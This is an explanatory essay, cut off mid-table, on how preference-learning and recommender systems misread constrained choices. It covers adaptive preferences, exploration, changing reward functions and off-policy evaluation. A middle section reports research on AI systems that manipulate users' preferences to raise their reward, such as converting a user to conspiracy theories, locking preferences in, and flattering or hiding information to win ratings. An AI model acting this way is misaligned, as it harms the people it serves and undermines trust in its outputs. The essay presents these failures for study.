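# Exploration and option expansion: finding out what people would choose beyond what they have been exposed to

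## Why past choices do not show what people would choose with more options

Many computer systems, called preference learners, infer what people want from what they have chosen and then act on the inference. The most familiar are recommender systems, which select the products, films or videos that a person sees on a website or in an app. Others work from ratings or ask people to compare two options. All preference learners are limited because people can only choose among the options they have, so their choices provide little or no information about other options. Exploration and option expansion are two ways to address this limitation. Exploration means showing someone an option to learn about it, even though another option currently looks better. Option expansion means deliberately adding options that a person has not had, or removing whatever kept her from using them.

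### One purchase log, four explanations

Suppose a household that buys its food through a grocery app has bought tinned vegetables for two years and never fresh ones. The app recommends more tinned vegetables, such as another brand, a larger pack or discounted sweetcorn. The household buys some of these, and the app raises its estimate of how much the household likes tinned vegetables.

The household may buy no fresh vegetables for any of several reasons. The app may never have offered any, because the local depot stocks only goods that keep. The remedy then is to stock them and show them. Or the app may have offered them, but they were too expensive or came in packs too large to finish before they spoiled. Showing them again would not help, though a smaller pack or a lower price might. The household may instead have tried fresh vegetables at a relative's table, before it ever used the app,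 and disliked them. In that case the app should keep recommending tins. Or the household may once have wanted fresh vegetables, been unable to have them, and come to think them not worth the trouble. The right response is less obvious in this case. Sending a free box or simply asking might lead the household to reconsider, but it could reasonably resent either.

The purchase log is the same in all four cases, so an algorithm that uses only the log will make the same recommendation to all four households, and it will be wrong for most of them. More purchase data will not help, because it will only record more tins.

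Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, put a version of this problem into mathematics. Their example is a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is the only one she notices. A robot that treats her as having weighed it against the cheaper, fuller packet beside it will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. The standard model behind such inferences gives the probability that a person picks option $c$ from a choice set $C$. For a simple purchase it reads:

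$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r_\theta(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r_\theta(c'))}$$

Here $\theta$ is a hypothesis about what the person likes, $r_\theta(c)$ is how good option $c$ is for her if the hypothesis is true, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better option. The inference can go wrong if $C$, the choice set, includes options she didn't have. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the app starts with even odds on two hypotheses: that the household likes tins better by one unit, and that it likes fresh vegetables better by one unit. If the app assumes both kinds were available, each purchase of a tin multiplies the odds in favour of tins by $e$, or about 2.7. After ten purchases the odds are about 22,000 to 1. But if tins were the only vegetables the household could get, it would have bought them under either hypothesis, so the odds should still be 1 to 1.

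The harm this mistake does varies. Freedman and colleagues simulated people and robots in small grid worlds, giving the robot a wrong model of what the person could have done. In the median case the error did no harm, because the robot behaved the same way regardless. The worst losses came when the model included the person's best option, which she did not actually have, and left out other options that she did have. In the most extreme case, the robot moved towards the opposite of her true preference. A household is in roughly this position if it cannot get fresh food through the app but has a street market nearby that the app has no record of.

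The problem is worst for constrained users, people whose past choices have been narrowed by poverty, distance, censorship, custom or a system's own selections. A rich household near a good market faces fewer of these limits, so its purchase log is a fair guide to its tastes in vegetables.

### Preferences that adjust to what is available

The household that has talked itself out of wanting fresh vegetables resembles the fox in the fable, who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Philosophers and economists call this an adaptive preference, one that someone forms by adjusting to a narrow set of options. The term comes from Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), which criticizes utilitarian theory for judging social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing by being shut out of the vineyard, since he does not want the grapes. But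 he stopped wanting them because he expected never to get them, so his indifference can hardly justify shutting him out. Likewise, if an app screen without fresh vegetables helped to produce the household's indifference, that indifference is a poor reason for keeping the screen as it is.

In *The Standard of Living*, a pair of lectures from 1985, Sen argued that people with very little may not desire things beyond their means, and that this can be because they lack hope of getting them, not because they don't value them. He thought desires and choices were useful but biased evidence, and that the bias in desires works against those who have least. He also noted that people often choose for reasons other than their own benefit. Someone buying food, for example, may be choosing what a relative likes.

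The best-known real case is in Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (2000). In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, she talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they had apparently felt no anger about their situation and did not think of themselves as malnourished; they "knew no other way." After it arrived, they petitioned the local government for water and electricity, and they would not have chosen to go back.

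The women may not be in the fox's situation. On Elster's definition, as Nussbaum explains it, a person with an adaptive preference first wanted the thing, then found it unattainable and came to value it less, without controlling or noticing the change. Elster distinguishes this from learning, and his rough test is whether the preference reverses when circumstances do. Someone who prefers the city when in the city and the country when in the country has adapted, whereas preferences learned from experience tend to last. Nothing in Nussbaum's account suggests that the women had once hoped for clean water and given up. One could equally say that they lacked information, which would make them more like the household that never had the offer.

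Not every adaptation is bad. As a child, Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she sees no harm in people dropping such ambitions. She argues that we need an account of what people have a right to before we can say which adaptations are regrettable, and that Elster does not give one. The designers of a grocery app will not get such an account from their data either.

Observers also tend to see adaptation where there is none. Robeyns reviews the evidence in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* and repeats the philosopher Serene Khader's warning against "psychologizing structural constraints", which here would mean assuming that a household that cannot afford fresh vegetables has stopped wanting them. Some evidence does point to real adaptation. Tania Burchardt, using a long-running study of British people born in 1970, found that past deprivation strongly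 influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education chose to do so. But Robeyns cites David Clark's judgement that the evidence from development studies gives the adaptation argument only limited support. It therefore seems sensible to check supply and price before assuming anything about the household's state of mind, because they are easier to check and a mistake about them is less insulting.

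### What trying something can do

"Exposure" to an option can mean seeing it, having it available, or trying it, and one can happen without another. The shopper had the cheap peanuts available but did not see them. Someone can see an advertisement for a farm shop's vegetables when the shop does not deliver to her, so the vegetables are not available to her. A household can scroll past spinach every week for years, with a button to order it, and never taste any. A claim that exposure changes what people choose means little unless one knows which of the three happened.

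Trying is the most informative of these for goods like food, but it can either reveal a preference or create one. Chapman and Gneezy (2024), in *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)*, describe a person who dislikes the idea of raw fish, tries sushi and finds the first bite delicious. This is preference discovery, in which trying something shows a person how much they like it but does not create the liking. Many people, however, dislike coffee at first and come to enjoy it after drinking it repeatedly, because they get used to the bitterness or associate the taste with the lift from the caffeine. Familiarity alone can have the same effect, as it does with music and pictures. When exposure creates the liking, the process is preference formation, and Chapman and Gneezy call the result an acquired taste.

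They separate both of these from habit, in which doing something becomes easier without becoming more enjoyable. A person paid to go to a gym learns where to park and when the pool is crowded, and may keep going for that reason. They also set aside people who want only the result of an activity. Their test is whether a person would press a magic button that delivered the result without the activity. Someone who would press it has not acquired a taste for the activity.

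If the household starts ordering carrots every week after a free box, the new log is also ambiguous. The household may have found out that it liked carrots all along, grown to like them, or merely got into a routine. In the first case, the orders correct a mistaken estimate of its tastes. But if the free box changed the tastes that the system was supposed to estimate, it is unclear whether the earlier or later ones should count. A single bad trial can also mislead. Chapman and Gneezy point out that skiing frightens most beginners and that only those who reach some proficiency find out whether they enjoy it. Cooking fresh vegetables is easier than skiing, but a household that has only used tinned ones may need more than one attempt to find out whether it likes them.

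In *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) argue that people often do not find out what they like, even over many years. Trying a new good means giving up a familiar one, so some preferences are never discovered. Learning is less likely for people who are poor, impatient or averse to risk, and for goods that are rare, expensive, available only in large quantities, or disappointing at first. A household on a tight budget that buys a bag of aubergines and hates them has lost part of a dinner, which a richer household would barely notice. In their model, people's choices eventually settle, but not necessarily on what they would like best. Pessimism about untried goods should also grow with time, probably because people try the goods they overrate and correct the error, but don't try the goods they underrate.

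The same three economists had earlier tested the idea in an online experiment, *Preference discovery*, first published in 2020. Participants chose among fictitious goods whose values the experimenters had set, starting with rough guesses about those values. They learned most but not all of their preferences, and sampled fewer new goods over time. Because the experimenters had set the values, they could check whether the choices participants settled on were correct. A grocery app can't check this, so two years of buying the same tins is weaker evidence of a shopper's preferences than it seems.

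### The feedback loop

*Preference discovery and experimentation* (Cooke, 2017) formally models a person who learns the value of a thing only by consuming it. She faces a trade-off between choosing well today and learning what would help her choose better later, so she may sensibly pick something less promising now. A system that learns her preferences faces the same trade-off on her behalf. It can exploit, by showing her the option it currently estimates to be best, or explore, by showing her an option to learn about it. There is a large mathematical literature on how to divide effort between the two, mostly under the name "bandit algorithms".

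Many recommender systems lean heavily towards exploitation. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues at Google, 2024) describes the feedback loop that tends to follow. People can respond only to what the system shows them, and the system trains on those responses before choosing what to show next. In the grocery case, the first screen is mostly tins because the household has bought tins. When the household buys another, the system logs the purchase as further evidence that it should show tins. Fresh vegetables are not on the screen, so the household doesn't buy them, and the system gets no purchase data that would lead it to show them. Exploration breaks this loop, but Su and colleagues note that recommending content the system is less certain about often lowers short-term engagement, so an operator who judges by this week's figures will be inclined to switch exploration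 off.

User exploration introduces people to things new to them, while item exploration gives new or obscure items a chance to find an audience. The household needs user exploration, but the term is ambiguous. *Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2022), a summary of a conference talk, defines it as identifying interests that the system does not know of or introducing people to new ones. The first discovers interests people already have, but the second may well form interests they did not have before.

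Early simulations suggested that the feedback loop narrows what people consume. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney and colleagues, 2017) found that retraining on data shaped by earlier recommendations made simulated users more alike, and that the users who were served less well were also homogenised more. However, in one setting examined in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022), a recommender that learned from randomly chosen data made users more alike than one trained in the ordinary loop did, so the loop cannot be the only cause. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon purchase data and found that the loop made each person's purchases more varied while concentrating total demand on a few popular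 items. Their follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), added music streaming and found that individual consumption may become more varied in this way, often but not always while total demand becomes more concentrated on popular items.

These are all simulations, and they disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how people respond. But the case for exploration holds even if the loop doesn't narrow what people choose. Suppose the app's recommendations add popular biscuits and a best-selling pasta sauce to the household's basket. The basket is now more varied, but the app still has no evidence about whether the household would choose fresh vegetables.

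The loop can change the person's preferences as well as the data. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a system which estimates someone's well-being from her behaviour also influences her later preferences and beliefs, and it lists "preference lock-in" among the resulting failures. A household that sees nothing but tins for long enough may come to prefer them. The app's estimate would then be accurate, in a sense, but the app would have helped create the preference it was estimating.

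### The order of the work

Anyone who wants a preference learner to do better has a series of jobs, and the earlier ones constrain the later.

1. Decide whether the target is what people prefer before they have experience of the added options or after it.
2. Find out which options the existing record holds no evidence about.
3. Choose a rule for how often to show something uncertain in place of the current favourite.
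4. Choose what to add, since most of what a person has never tried she would not like.
5. Open access where supply or distance is the obstacle, as when a supermarket opens in a food desert, a neighbourhood with little fresh food for sale.
6. Pay for the first try where price or the risk of waste is the obstacle.
7. Randomise who gets the exposure, so that its effect does not get mixed up with everything else that changes in people's lives.
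8. Go on measuring after the subsidy or the prompting has ended.
9. Count what the exploration costs, including what it costs the people who sit through bad suggestions, and decide when to stop.
10. Settle what people must agree to, and what a system may do for their benefit without asking.

Consent comes last only because nobody can describe a trial honestly to participants until they know what it involves. Participants must still be asked for their consent before the first box of vegetables goes out.

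## Deciding whether preferences before or after exposure are the target

The first job on the list is to decide whose preferences the system should satisfy, which may mean choosing between one person's preferences at different times. Suppose a shopper in the household that has only ever bought tinned vegetables expects fresh ones to be a nuisance and would rather not have them. After a few weeks of cooking them, she likes them and would be annoyed to lose them. An engineer who could predict both attitudes exactly would still have to choose which one to satisfy before sending the first box.

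### Three ways to keep score

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states this choice mathematically. It starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), the usual model of a system that acts step by step. An MDP has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probabilities of reaching each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

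Carroll and colleagues' Dynamic Reward MDP allows the reward function to change, unlike the usual model, where it is fixed. At each step the person is in some cognitive state $\theta$, which covers her tastes, beliefs and moods, and each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. An action can move her to a different $\theta$ and so change how she rates everything afterwards.

"Maximise the reward" is now an incomplete instruction, because there are several reward functions to choose from. Write $s_t$ for the state and $a_t$ for the action at step $t$, and let there be $H$ steps. Three natural ways to score them are:

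- by the self of each moment: $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$
- by the initial self: $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$
- by the final self: $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$

Suppose the app can send the shopper fresh vegetables every week for five weeks, and the first box changes her mind. Her initial self rates a week of fresh vegetables at −1, her exposed self rates it at +2, and both rate another week of tins at 0. If the initial self scores all five weeks, the boxes total −5, compared with 0 for tins, so the app should leave her alone. If each week's self scores that week, the first box scores −1 and the other four score +2 each. The total is +7, so the app should send them. If the final self scores all five weeks, including the first box, which she disliked at the time, the total is +10.

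Designers tend to make this choice even when they never think about it. Carroll and colleagues argued in 2024 that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to optimising the moment-by-moment score, and chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers come closest to optimising the final-self score. A system that learns someone's preferences once and then optimises for them comes closest to the initial-self score. They admit that these matches rest on simplifications.

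### How each score can go wrong

The moment-by-moment score can reward a system for changing someone's preferences, though it may look the fairest of the three because whoever lives through a week gets to judge it. In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now rates being left alone at 10 and seeing the material at −100, but as a conspiracy theorist he would rate them at −100 and +100. Over three steps, showing him the material every time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone scores 30. A system that maximises this score over three or more steps will therefore convert Bob and keep showing him the material.

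Adjusting the ratings would not settle the question, because both Bobs could keep doing it indefinitely. One could argue that if Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his −100 should grow with the length of time he would spend as one. But the converted Bob could inflate his own ratings for the same reason, and the first Bob could respond by adjusting his again. Adding the ratings up also assumes that both Bobs use the same scale, which philosophers and economists dispute.

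Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases with two selves and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the changed self can be more satisfied on average than the original ever could be, a system that maximises the moment-by-moment score and plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. The original self's objection lowers the score only once, so later gains eventually outweigh it. Even if the shopper rated her first box at −100, changing her preferences would give the app a higher total score after 52 weekly boxes.

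Planning only one step ahead would spare both her and Bob, but a system that plans this way will choose clickbait, which gets more clicks today but makes readers trust the site less later.

Scoring by the initial self protects Bob only if the system first measures his preferences before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he is already one, the policy that scores best will keep him one and steer him back if he drifts away. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Measuring again later may not help, because a locked-in Bob will report that he likes things as they are.

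A system that maximizes the initial-self score can even push people away from who they were. Carroll and colleagues adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. The score would be highest if the system pushed him into poetry and kept him there, however unhappy he became.

The final-self score is the easiest to abuse because it ignores the earlier selves' ratings. In Bob's case, it favours converting him even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues think flattery by chatbots may have a similar cause. People rate an answer after reading it, so an answer that wins them over by flattery or by hiding something can score as well as a good one.

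They compare eight objectives in all. Here is how each would treat the five weeks of vegetables, assuming that the shopper's tastes would not change without the app.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Score for five boxes | Send them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self of each week | +7 | Yes |
| Final reward | The self at the end | +10 | Yes |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | −5 | No |
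| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would have had without the app | −5 | No |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self of each week, but the app may not alter her tastes | Ruled out | No |
| Myopic reward | This week's self, for this week only | −1 for the first box | No |
| Privileged reward | Whichever self the designer picks | −5 or +10 | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every self, each of whom must do at least as well as with no system | −5 and +10 | No |

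Carroll and colleagues compared eight notions of alignment and found that, in their own examples, each one either invites influence that people could reasonably object to or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. Better data would not remove this difficulty, because they already assumed that the designer knew every reward function and every probability.

Five of the eight objectives leave the shopper with her tins. Most of these cautious objectives judge safety by comparison with a world without the system, which is sensible for Bob. For a constrained user, however, this treats a narrow set of options as the neutral starting point.

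### The same numbers can describe a benefit or a manipulation

Carroll and colleagues argue that there may be no score that both gets the shopper her vegetables and leaves Bob alone, though most people would want both. In another of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want the nudge. Once energised, she wants to be nudged even when she is tired. The states, actions, probabilities and ratings are identical to Bob's, so a rule that uses only these must treat Bob and Diana alike. Anyone who thinks Diana should be nudged and Bob should be left alone will think the rule is wrong about one of them.

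The shopper's numbers are no more informative. If the vegetables were replaced with a gambling game that she found distasteful in the first week and couldn't stop playing by the second, her ratings could still be −1 and +2, and the totals would still be −5, +7 and +10.

Carroll and colleagues concede that the argument depends partly on how much the model leaves out. A fuller description might include how the change came about, which would distinguish the two cases. They doubt that designers could ever write down everything relevant, but designers can write down some of it, and later researchers have tried to identify which parts.

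*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences, which a system should follow, from changes it might ignore. Someone's later answers should count if they reflect better-formed views, but perhaps not if the person has merely stopped weighing all the available information. The paper suggests giving earlier and later answers different weights when the change is legitimate, and using methods that tolerate noise when people are simply inconsistent. Someone has to decide which kind of change has occurred before applying these methods.

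*Constructive Alignment* replies to Carroll and colleagues more directly. It objects that doing nothing always satisfies ParetoUD, so in practice that objective would often recommend it. The paper instead proposes constraints on how a system may change people. One, reflective endorsement, requires that the person, looking back at the end, would not much prefer to have gone another way. Another, bounded influence, limits how far her preferences may move from where a baseline policy would have taken them, at any one time and in total. A third forbids worsening factual errors that shape what she wants.

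The shopper's five weeks and five weeks of the gambling game both pass the endorsement constraint, because the final self judges the earlier weeks. The influence limit depends on numbers the designer must choose. If the rating of −1 or +2 stands for her preferences, she is 3 units from the baseline in each of the last four weeks, or 12 in total. A limit of 10 would forbid the vegetables, and a limit of 15 would allow the game. The constraint on factual errors works better, because it would rule out an app that lied about the odds of winning but allow one that sent carrots without misleading her.

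*Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that a no-intervention baseline works for preventing manipulation but fails where the course a person is already on reflects structural harm. Nussbaum's villagers would be an example, since measured against that baseline, the government programme greatly influenced their preferences.

Carroll and colleagues considered one person at a time, while *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers whole populations. In a population, the effect of aligning closely with people's current preferences also depends on how fast circumstances change, how people are connected and how much they differ. The same applies to a grocery app with millions of users, since what one household comes to like may spread to its neighbours.

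### Judges who have known both

An old argument favours preferences after exposure. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill held that if all or almost all people who have experienced two pleasures prefer one of them, that one is the more desirable. He counted only people who know both as competent judges, so by his standard the shopper, who knows only tins before her first box, isn't qualified to compare.

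The idea is practical for a preference learner, which can look for competent judges among its other users. If nine in ten households that have cooked with both tinned and fresh vegetables prefer fresh, that is some reason to think this household would too. But the households that tried fresh vegetables were probably the ones that expected to like them, so they may be poor guides to the rest. They may also have had better kitchens or more time.

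Competence doesn't distinguish Bob from Diana either, since Bob the conspiracy theorist has lived both ways and prefers the second. Mill knew that people sometimes give up what he called higher pleasures for lower ones, and he replied that they had lost the capacity to enjoy the higher. One could say the same of Bob, but then the judges' experience no longer settles the matter, because someone must first decide which judges still have their capacities.

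Elster's contrast between learning and adaptation concerns how a preference arose and whether it would survive a change of circumstances, rather than which self is judging. It is usually a reason to distrust the initial self, but it applies to the exposed self as well. Suppose the shopper moves to an island with no fresh produce and within a month decides that it was never worth the washing and chopping. Her enthusiasm then looks like an adjustment to having fresh produce available, just as her earlier indifference was an adjustment to not having it. If she keeps missing it, she probably learned something. But a craving for the gambling game might also survive the move, so a preference can last without having been learned.

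### When the experience changes the person

Some experiences make the comparison even harder. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) distinguishes two ways an experience can transform someone. An epistemic transformation teaches a person something "she could not have learned without having that kind of experience" (quoted in Friedman 2015, *Epistemically Transformative Experience*). A personal transformation changes her point of view so much that her core preferences change too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example of both.

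Eating aubergine for the first time is epistemically transformative in a very small way, since nobody can learn how it tastes by reading the label, but it's unlikely to change who the person is. Emigration or parenthood may well do so, and then the person lacks information beforehand and has different standards afterwards. Paul responds that people can value the discovery itself. In a passage reproduced in Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Paul argues that even choices that bring hardship are revealing, because people find out what it is like to live with them and with the preferences that result. A person can have this reason for choosing something herself, but it gives much less support to a system that makes the choice for her.

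Law and public policy have a similar debate about nudges, changes in how options are presented that leave people free to choose. A popular standard is that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, finds this standard clear enough when people already know what they want or want help with self-control. But the standard gives no single answer when people would be content with either outcome, or when the nudge itself shapes their later preference. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same problem in life-changing decisions, where people might be happy with whichever option they choose. They suggest that direct evidence about welfare may settle such cases, though they see serious difficulties in comparing such different lives. For the shopper, this would be evidence about her diet and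 health, which her ratings could not provide.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, prefers a compromise among a person's past, present and future selves. He had spent more than a decade deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that doing so might change his values. *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a later blog post, describes a person as something like a corporate body made up of selves with different values. Pettigrew's rule is to decide using one's current beliefs about the world and a weighted average of what all these selves value.

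Applied to the vegetables, the rule needs only one weight. Let the exposed self have weight $w$ and the initial self the rest. The five boxes are then worth

$$5\,[\,2w - (1-w)\,] = 15w - 5,$$

so the app should send them if $w$ is more than a third. With equal weights they are worth 2.5. But this assumes that the two selves' units are comparable. If a rating of −1 from the initial self expresses as much as −3 would from the exposed self, the exposed self needs a weight above three fifths. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether we can compare selves in this way, and several more to setting the weights. Nothing in a purchase log would tell an engineer what they should be.

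Pettigrew also gives two good counterexamples to trusting the final self. Deborah has a virus, and a child she conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. If she conceives now, she will love that child, would not exchange it for any other, and so will be glad of her choice. Most people would still tell her to wait. Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards above what the novel could meet, so she would wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she'll wish she had, so deferring to her later self would lead to regret either way.

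### Preferences that were there all along

For ordinary goods, the discovered preference hypothesis would avoid much of this problem. The economist Charles Plott proposed it in the 1990s, and it holds that people have stable underlying preferences and discover them through experience. In *Discovered Preferences for Risky and Non-Risky Goods*, Jacobson, Delaney and Moenig (2014) built the hypothesis into standard choice theory. They argue that it can explain why people reverse their choices and why their errors decline with repetition.

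If the hypothesis is true of the shopper, she had one set of preferences all along. Her −1 was a mistaken forecast, and she would have said +2 at the start if she had known. In that case, the app should go by her answer after exposure, because she is then better informed about preferences she already had.

Under the hypothesis, a trial can also be worthwhile to the initial self if she knows that she is guessing, as Cooke's model of learning by consumption shows. Suppose the shopper thinks there is one chance in five that fresh vegetables would be worth +2 a week to her and four in five that they would be worth −1.75. Her average guess is still −1, so she would refuse five boxes. But she can try one and stop if she dislikes it. The first box is worth −1 on average. One time in five she then gets four more good weeks worth 8, which adds 1.6 on average. By her own initial estimate, a trial she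 is free to stop is therefore worth +0.6. The vegetables were rejected under the initial-self objective because the five-period example treated her guess as a settled taste and all five boxes as a package. Her guess may also be too low, since Delaney and colleagues predict that people grow more pessimistic about goods they haven't tried.

It is uncertain how far the hypothesis holds outside the laboratory. The experimenters in *Preference discovery* set the value of the goods, but nobody has done that for the shopper and her spinach. If her liking grows through repetition alone, there may have been no preference to discover. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any method could recover a person's one true reward function, even if she has one.

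If people could predict how exposure would change their tastes, they could take their later preferences into account beforehand. Kahneman and Snell (1992) tested this ability in *Predicting a changing taste* by asking participants to predict how much they would like something after a week of daily exposure, then giving them that exposure. The pilot study used ice cream and short pieces of music, and the main study used plain yogurt and short pieces of music. Participants most often predicted that their liking would fall, even when they came to like the item more or dislike it less. Across individuals, predicted changes had little or no correlation with actual changes.

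Eating a dull yogurt for a week is a narrow test, and tastes in the study were fairly stable overall. *Predicting Future Feelings* points out that most predictions of feelings are reasonably accurate, since people know they will feel bad if they lose their job or fail an exam. People can foresee how they will feel about familiar kinds of event, but they seem to have little idea whether repetition will make them like something more or less. For the grocery app, the shopper's statement that she dislikes fresh vegetables now is useful evidence, but her prediction that she would never come to like them is very weak evidence.

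### Tests that designers can use

Since the ratings alone can't show whether a change was for the better, designers need other evidence. The most obvious test is to keep both options available and see whether people return to the old one. When the free boxes end, the app can show tinned and fresh vegetables side by side at similar prices. If the shopper keeps buying fresh, that is some evidence that the change was for the better.

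It may be weak evidence, because people also stick with the option they were given. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, whose employer automatically enrols her in a cheap, basic health plan. She prefers it and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world, the default is a generous, expensive plan, and she prefers that one. A better test would start some people on each option and then let everyone switch freely. If both groups end up choosing the same thing, the starting point probably didn't create the preference. The gambling game could pass this test too, because both groups could get hooked on it.

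Going back is also weak evidence if it happens early. Participants in the *Preference discovery* experiment reversed their choices mostly in the early rounds, while they were still learning. A shopper who returns to tins in the second week may be reacting to a single bad cauliflower.

Designers can also ask people afterwards whether they are glad of the change. But Deborah's case shows that being glad of a change doesn't always justify it, and people can be unreliable about their own choices. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) asked supermarket shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly swapped the contents and had them taste their "choice" again and explain it. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. If people will explain a preference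 for the jam they turned down a minute ago, a satisfied answer to a survey about vegetables is weak evidence.

A harder test is whether the person keeps the preference after learning how it came about. The app could tell the shopper that it had put fresh vegetables at the top of her screen for a month, and ask whether she wants it to continue. Someone who learns she was misled about prices or health may well change her mind. But the converted Bob may dismiss the explanation as part of the conspiracy, and someone who came to like something through repetition may still like it after hearing about the repetition.

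The last test is to ask people, before the exposure, whether they would welcome the change in their preferences. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued it slightly less, and he expects that spending time with a more light-hearted friend would change him this way. Similarly, if a shopper says she wishes she liked vegetables, sending her a box of them serves both her present preferences and the ones she may develop. The test misses people like Elster's fox, who doesn't wish he wanted the grapes he can't reach.

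For them, offering a single small box, with nothing to cancel afterwards, is easier to justify than planning to change their tastes, since even someone who is sceptical beforehand may think one try worthwhile. This works only if the person can still judge the option and give it up after trying it. A box of carrots meets that condition, but an addictive game may not. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a single exposure is enough to convert Bob.

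## Checking which options the record of choices says nothing about

Once designers have settled whose preferences count, they need to know which options the existing record gives evidence about. For the household that buys only tinned vegetables, they need to check the screens it was shown over two years as well as its purchases, since the purchases alone don't show what was on offer. Chaney and colleagues, in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, advise platforms to at least log information about the recommender in use alongside what people did.

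### Propensity and overlap

An option's propensity is the system's probability of showing it to a given person in given circumstances. If the app fills a slot on its home screen by lottery and 2 of the 100 tickets are for carrots, the propensity of carrots is 0.02. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) describes a log with four entries for each display: the person and circumstances, the option shown, the reward (here, 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise) and the propensity.

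With such a log, an analyst can estimate how often people would buy carrots if the app always showed them, even though it rarely did. The inverse propensity estimate divides each reward by the propensity, counts displays of anything else as zero, and takes the mean:

$$\hat V(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]\; r_i}{\pi_0(a \mid x_i)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of displays, $a_i$ is the option shown in display $i$, $r_i$ is the reward, and $\pi_0(a \mid x_i)$ is the propensity of option $a$ for the person and circumstances $x_i$. Suppose that in 1,000 displays the app shows carrots 20 times and people buy them 8 times. Each purchase counts as 1/0.02, or 50, so the estimate is 8 × 50 / 1,000 = 0.40. Its standard error is

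$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40/0.02 - 0.40^2}{1000}} \approx 0.14,$$

so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.12 and 0.68. With a propensity of 0.002, carrots would appear about twice and the standard error would be about 0.45, which is useless for a rate that must lie between 0 and 1.

An option with a propensity of zero has no estimate. The overlap condition, also called full support, requires a propensity above zero for every option one wants to evaluate, in every situation where one might show it. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) notes that a log contains no information about the reward from actions the system never chose.

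Software may not warn about this gap. When an analyst evaluates a whole recommendation rule, options that the old system never showed add nothing to the sum. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the estimate then leaves out exactly the reward the rule would have earned from those options. If rewards are purchases, a rule that recommends only fresh vegetables looks worthless if the old system never showed them. If rewards are losses, the rule looks better than it is, because the missing options count as zero, the best possible score. In their example, rewards lie between −1 and 0, a good rule earns −0.1 and a bad one earns −0.7. If the bad rule makes 60% of its choices among options missing from the log, it can look as good as the good rule, even with unlimited data.

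They compare three remedies: forbidding the uncovered options, guessing their rewards from similar cases, and allowing only rules that seldom use them. The third worked particularly well in their experiments. It is sensible for an operator who wants to avoid a disaster, but it tends to keep fresh vegetables off the household's screen. Guessing the rewards might put fresh vegetables on the screen, if the households that did see them resemble this one in the ways that matter.

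Sometimes the assumption can be fairly weak. Suppose the app shows fresh vegetables to every household within ten kilometres of the depot and to none beyond. Every household's propensity is either 0 or 1, but those just inside the line are probably much like those just outside. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* develops an estimator that uses such local variation. It would help with a household eleven kilometres away, but not much with one sixty kilometres away.

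### What an audit should check

An auditor should first check coverage, broken down by group as well as by option. The totals below are the same as in the carrot example, but now half the displays went to villages where the app never shows carrots.

| Households | Displays | Propensity of carrots | Times shown | Times bought | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 500 | 0.04 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 |
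| Villages | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| All, using the average propensity | 1,000 | 0.02 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 |

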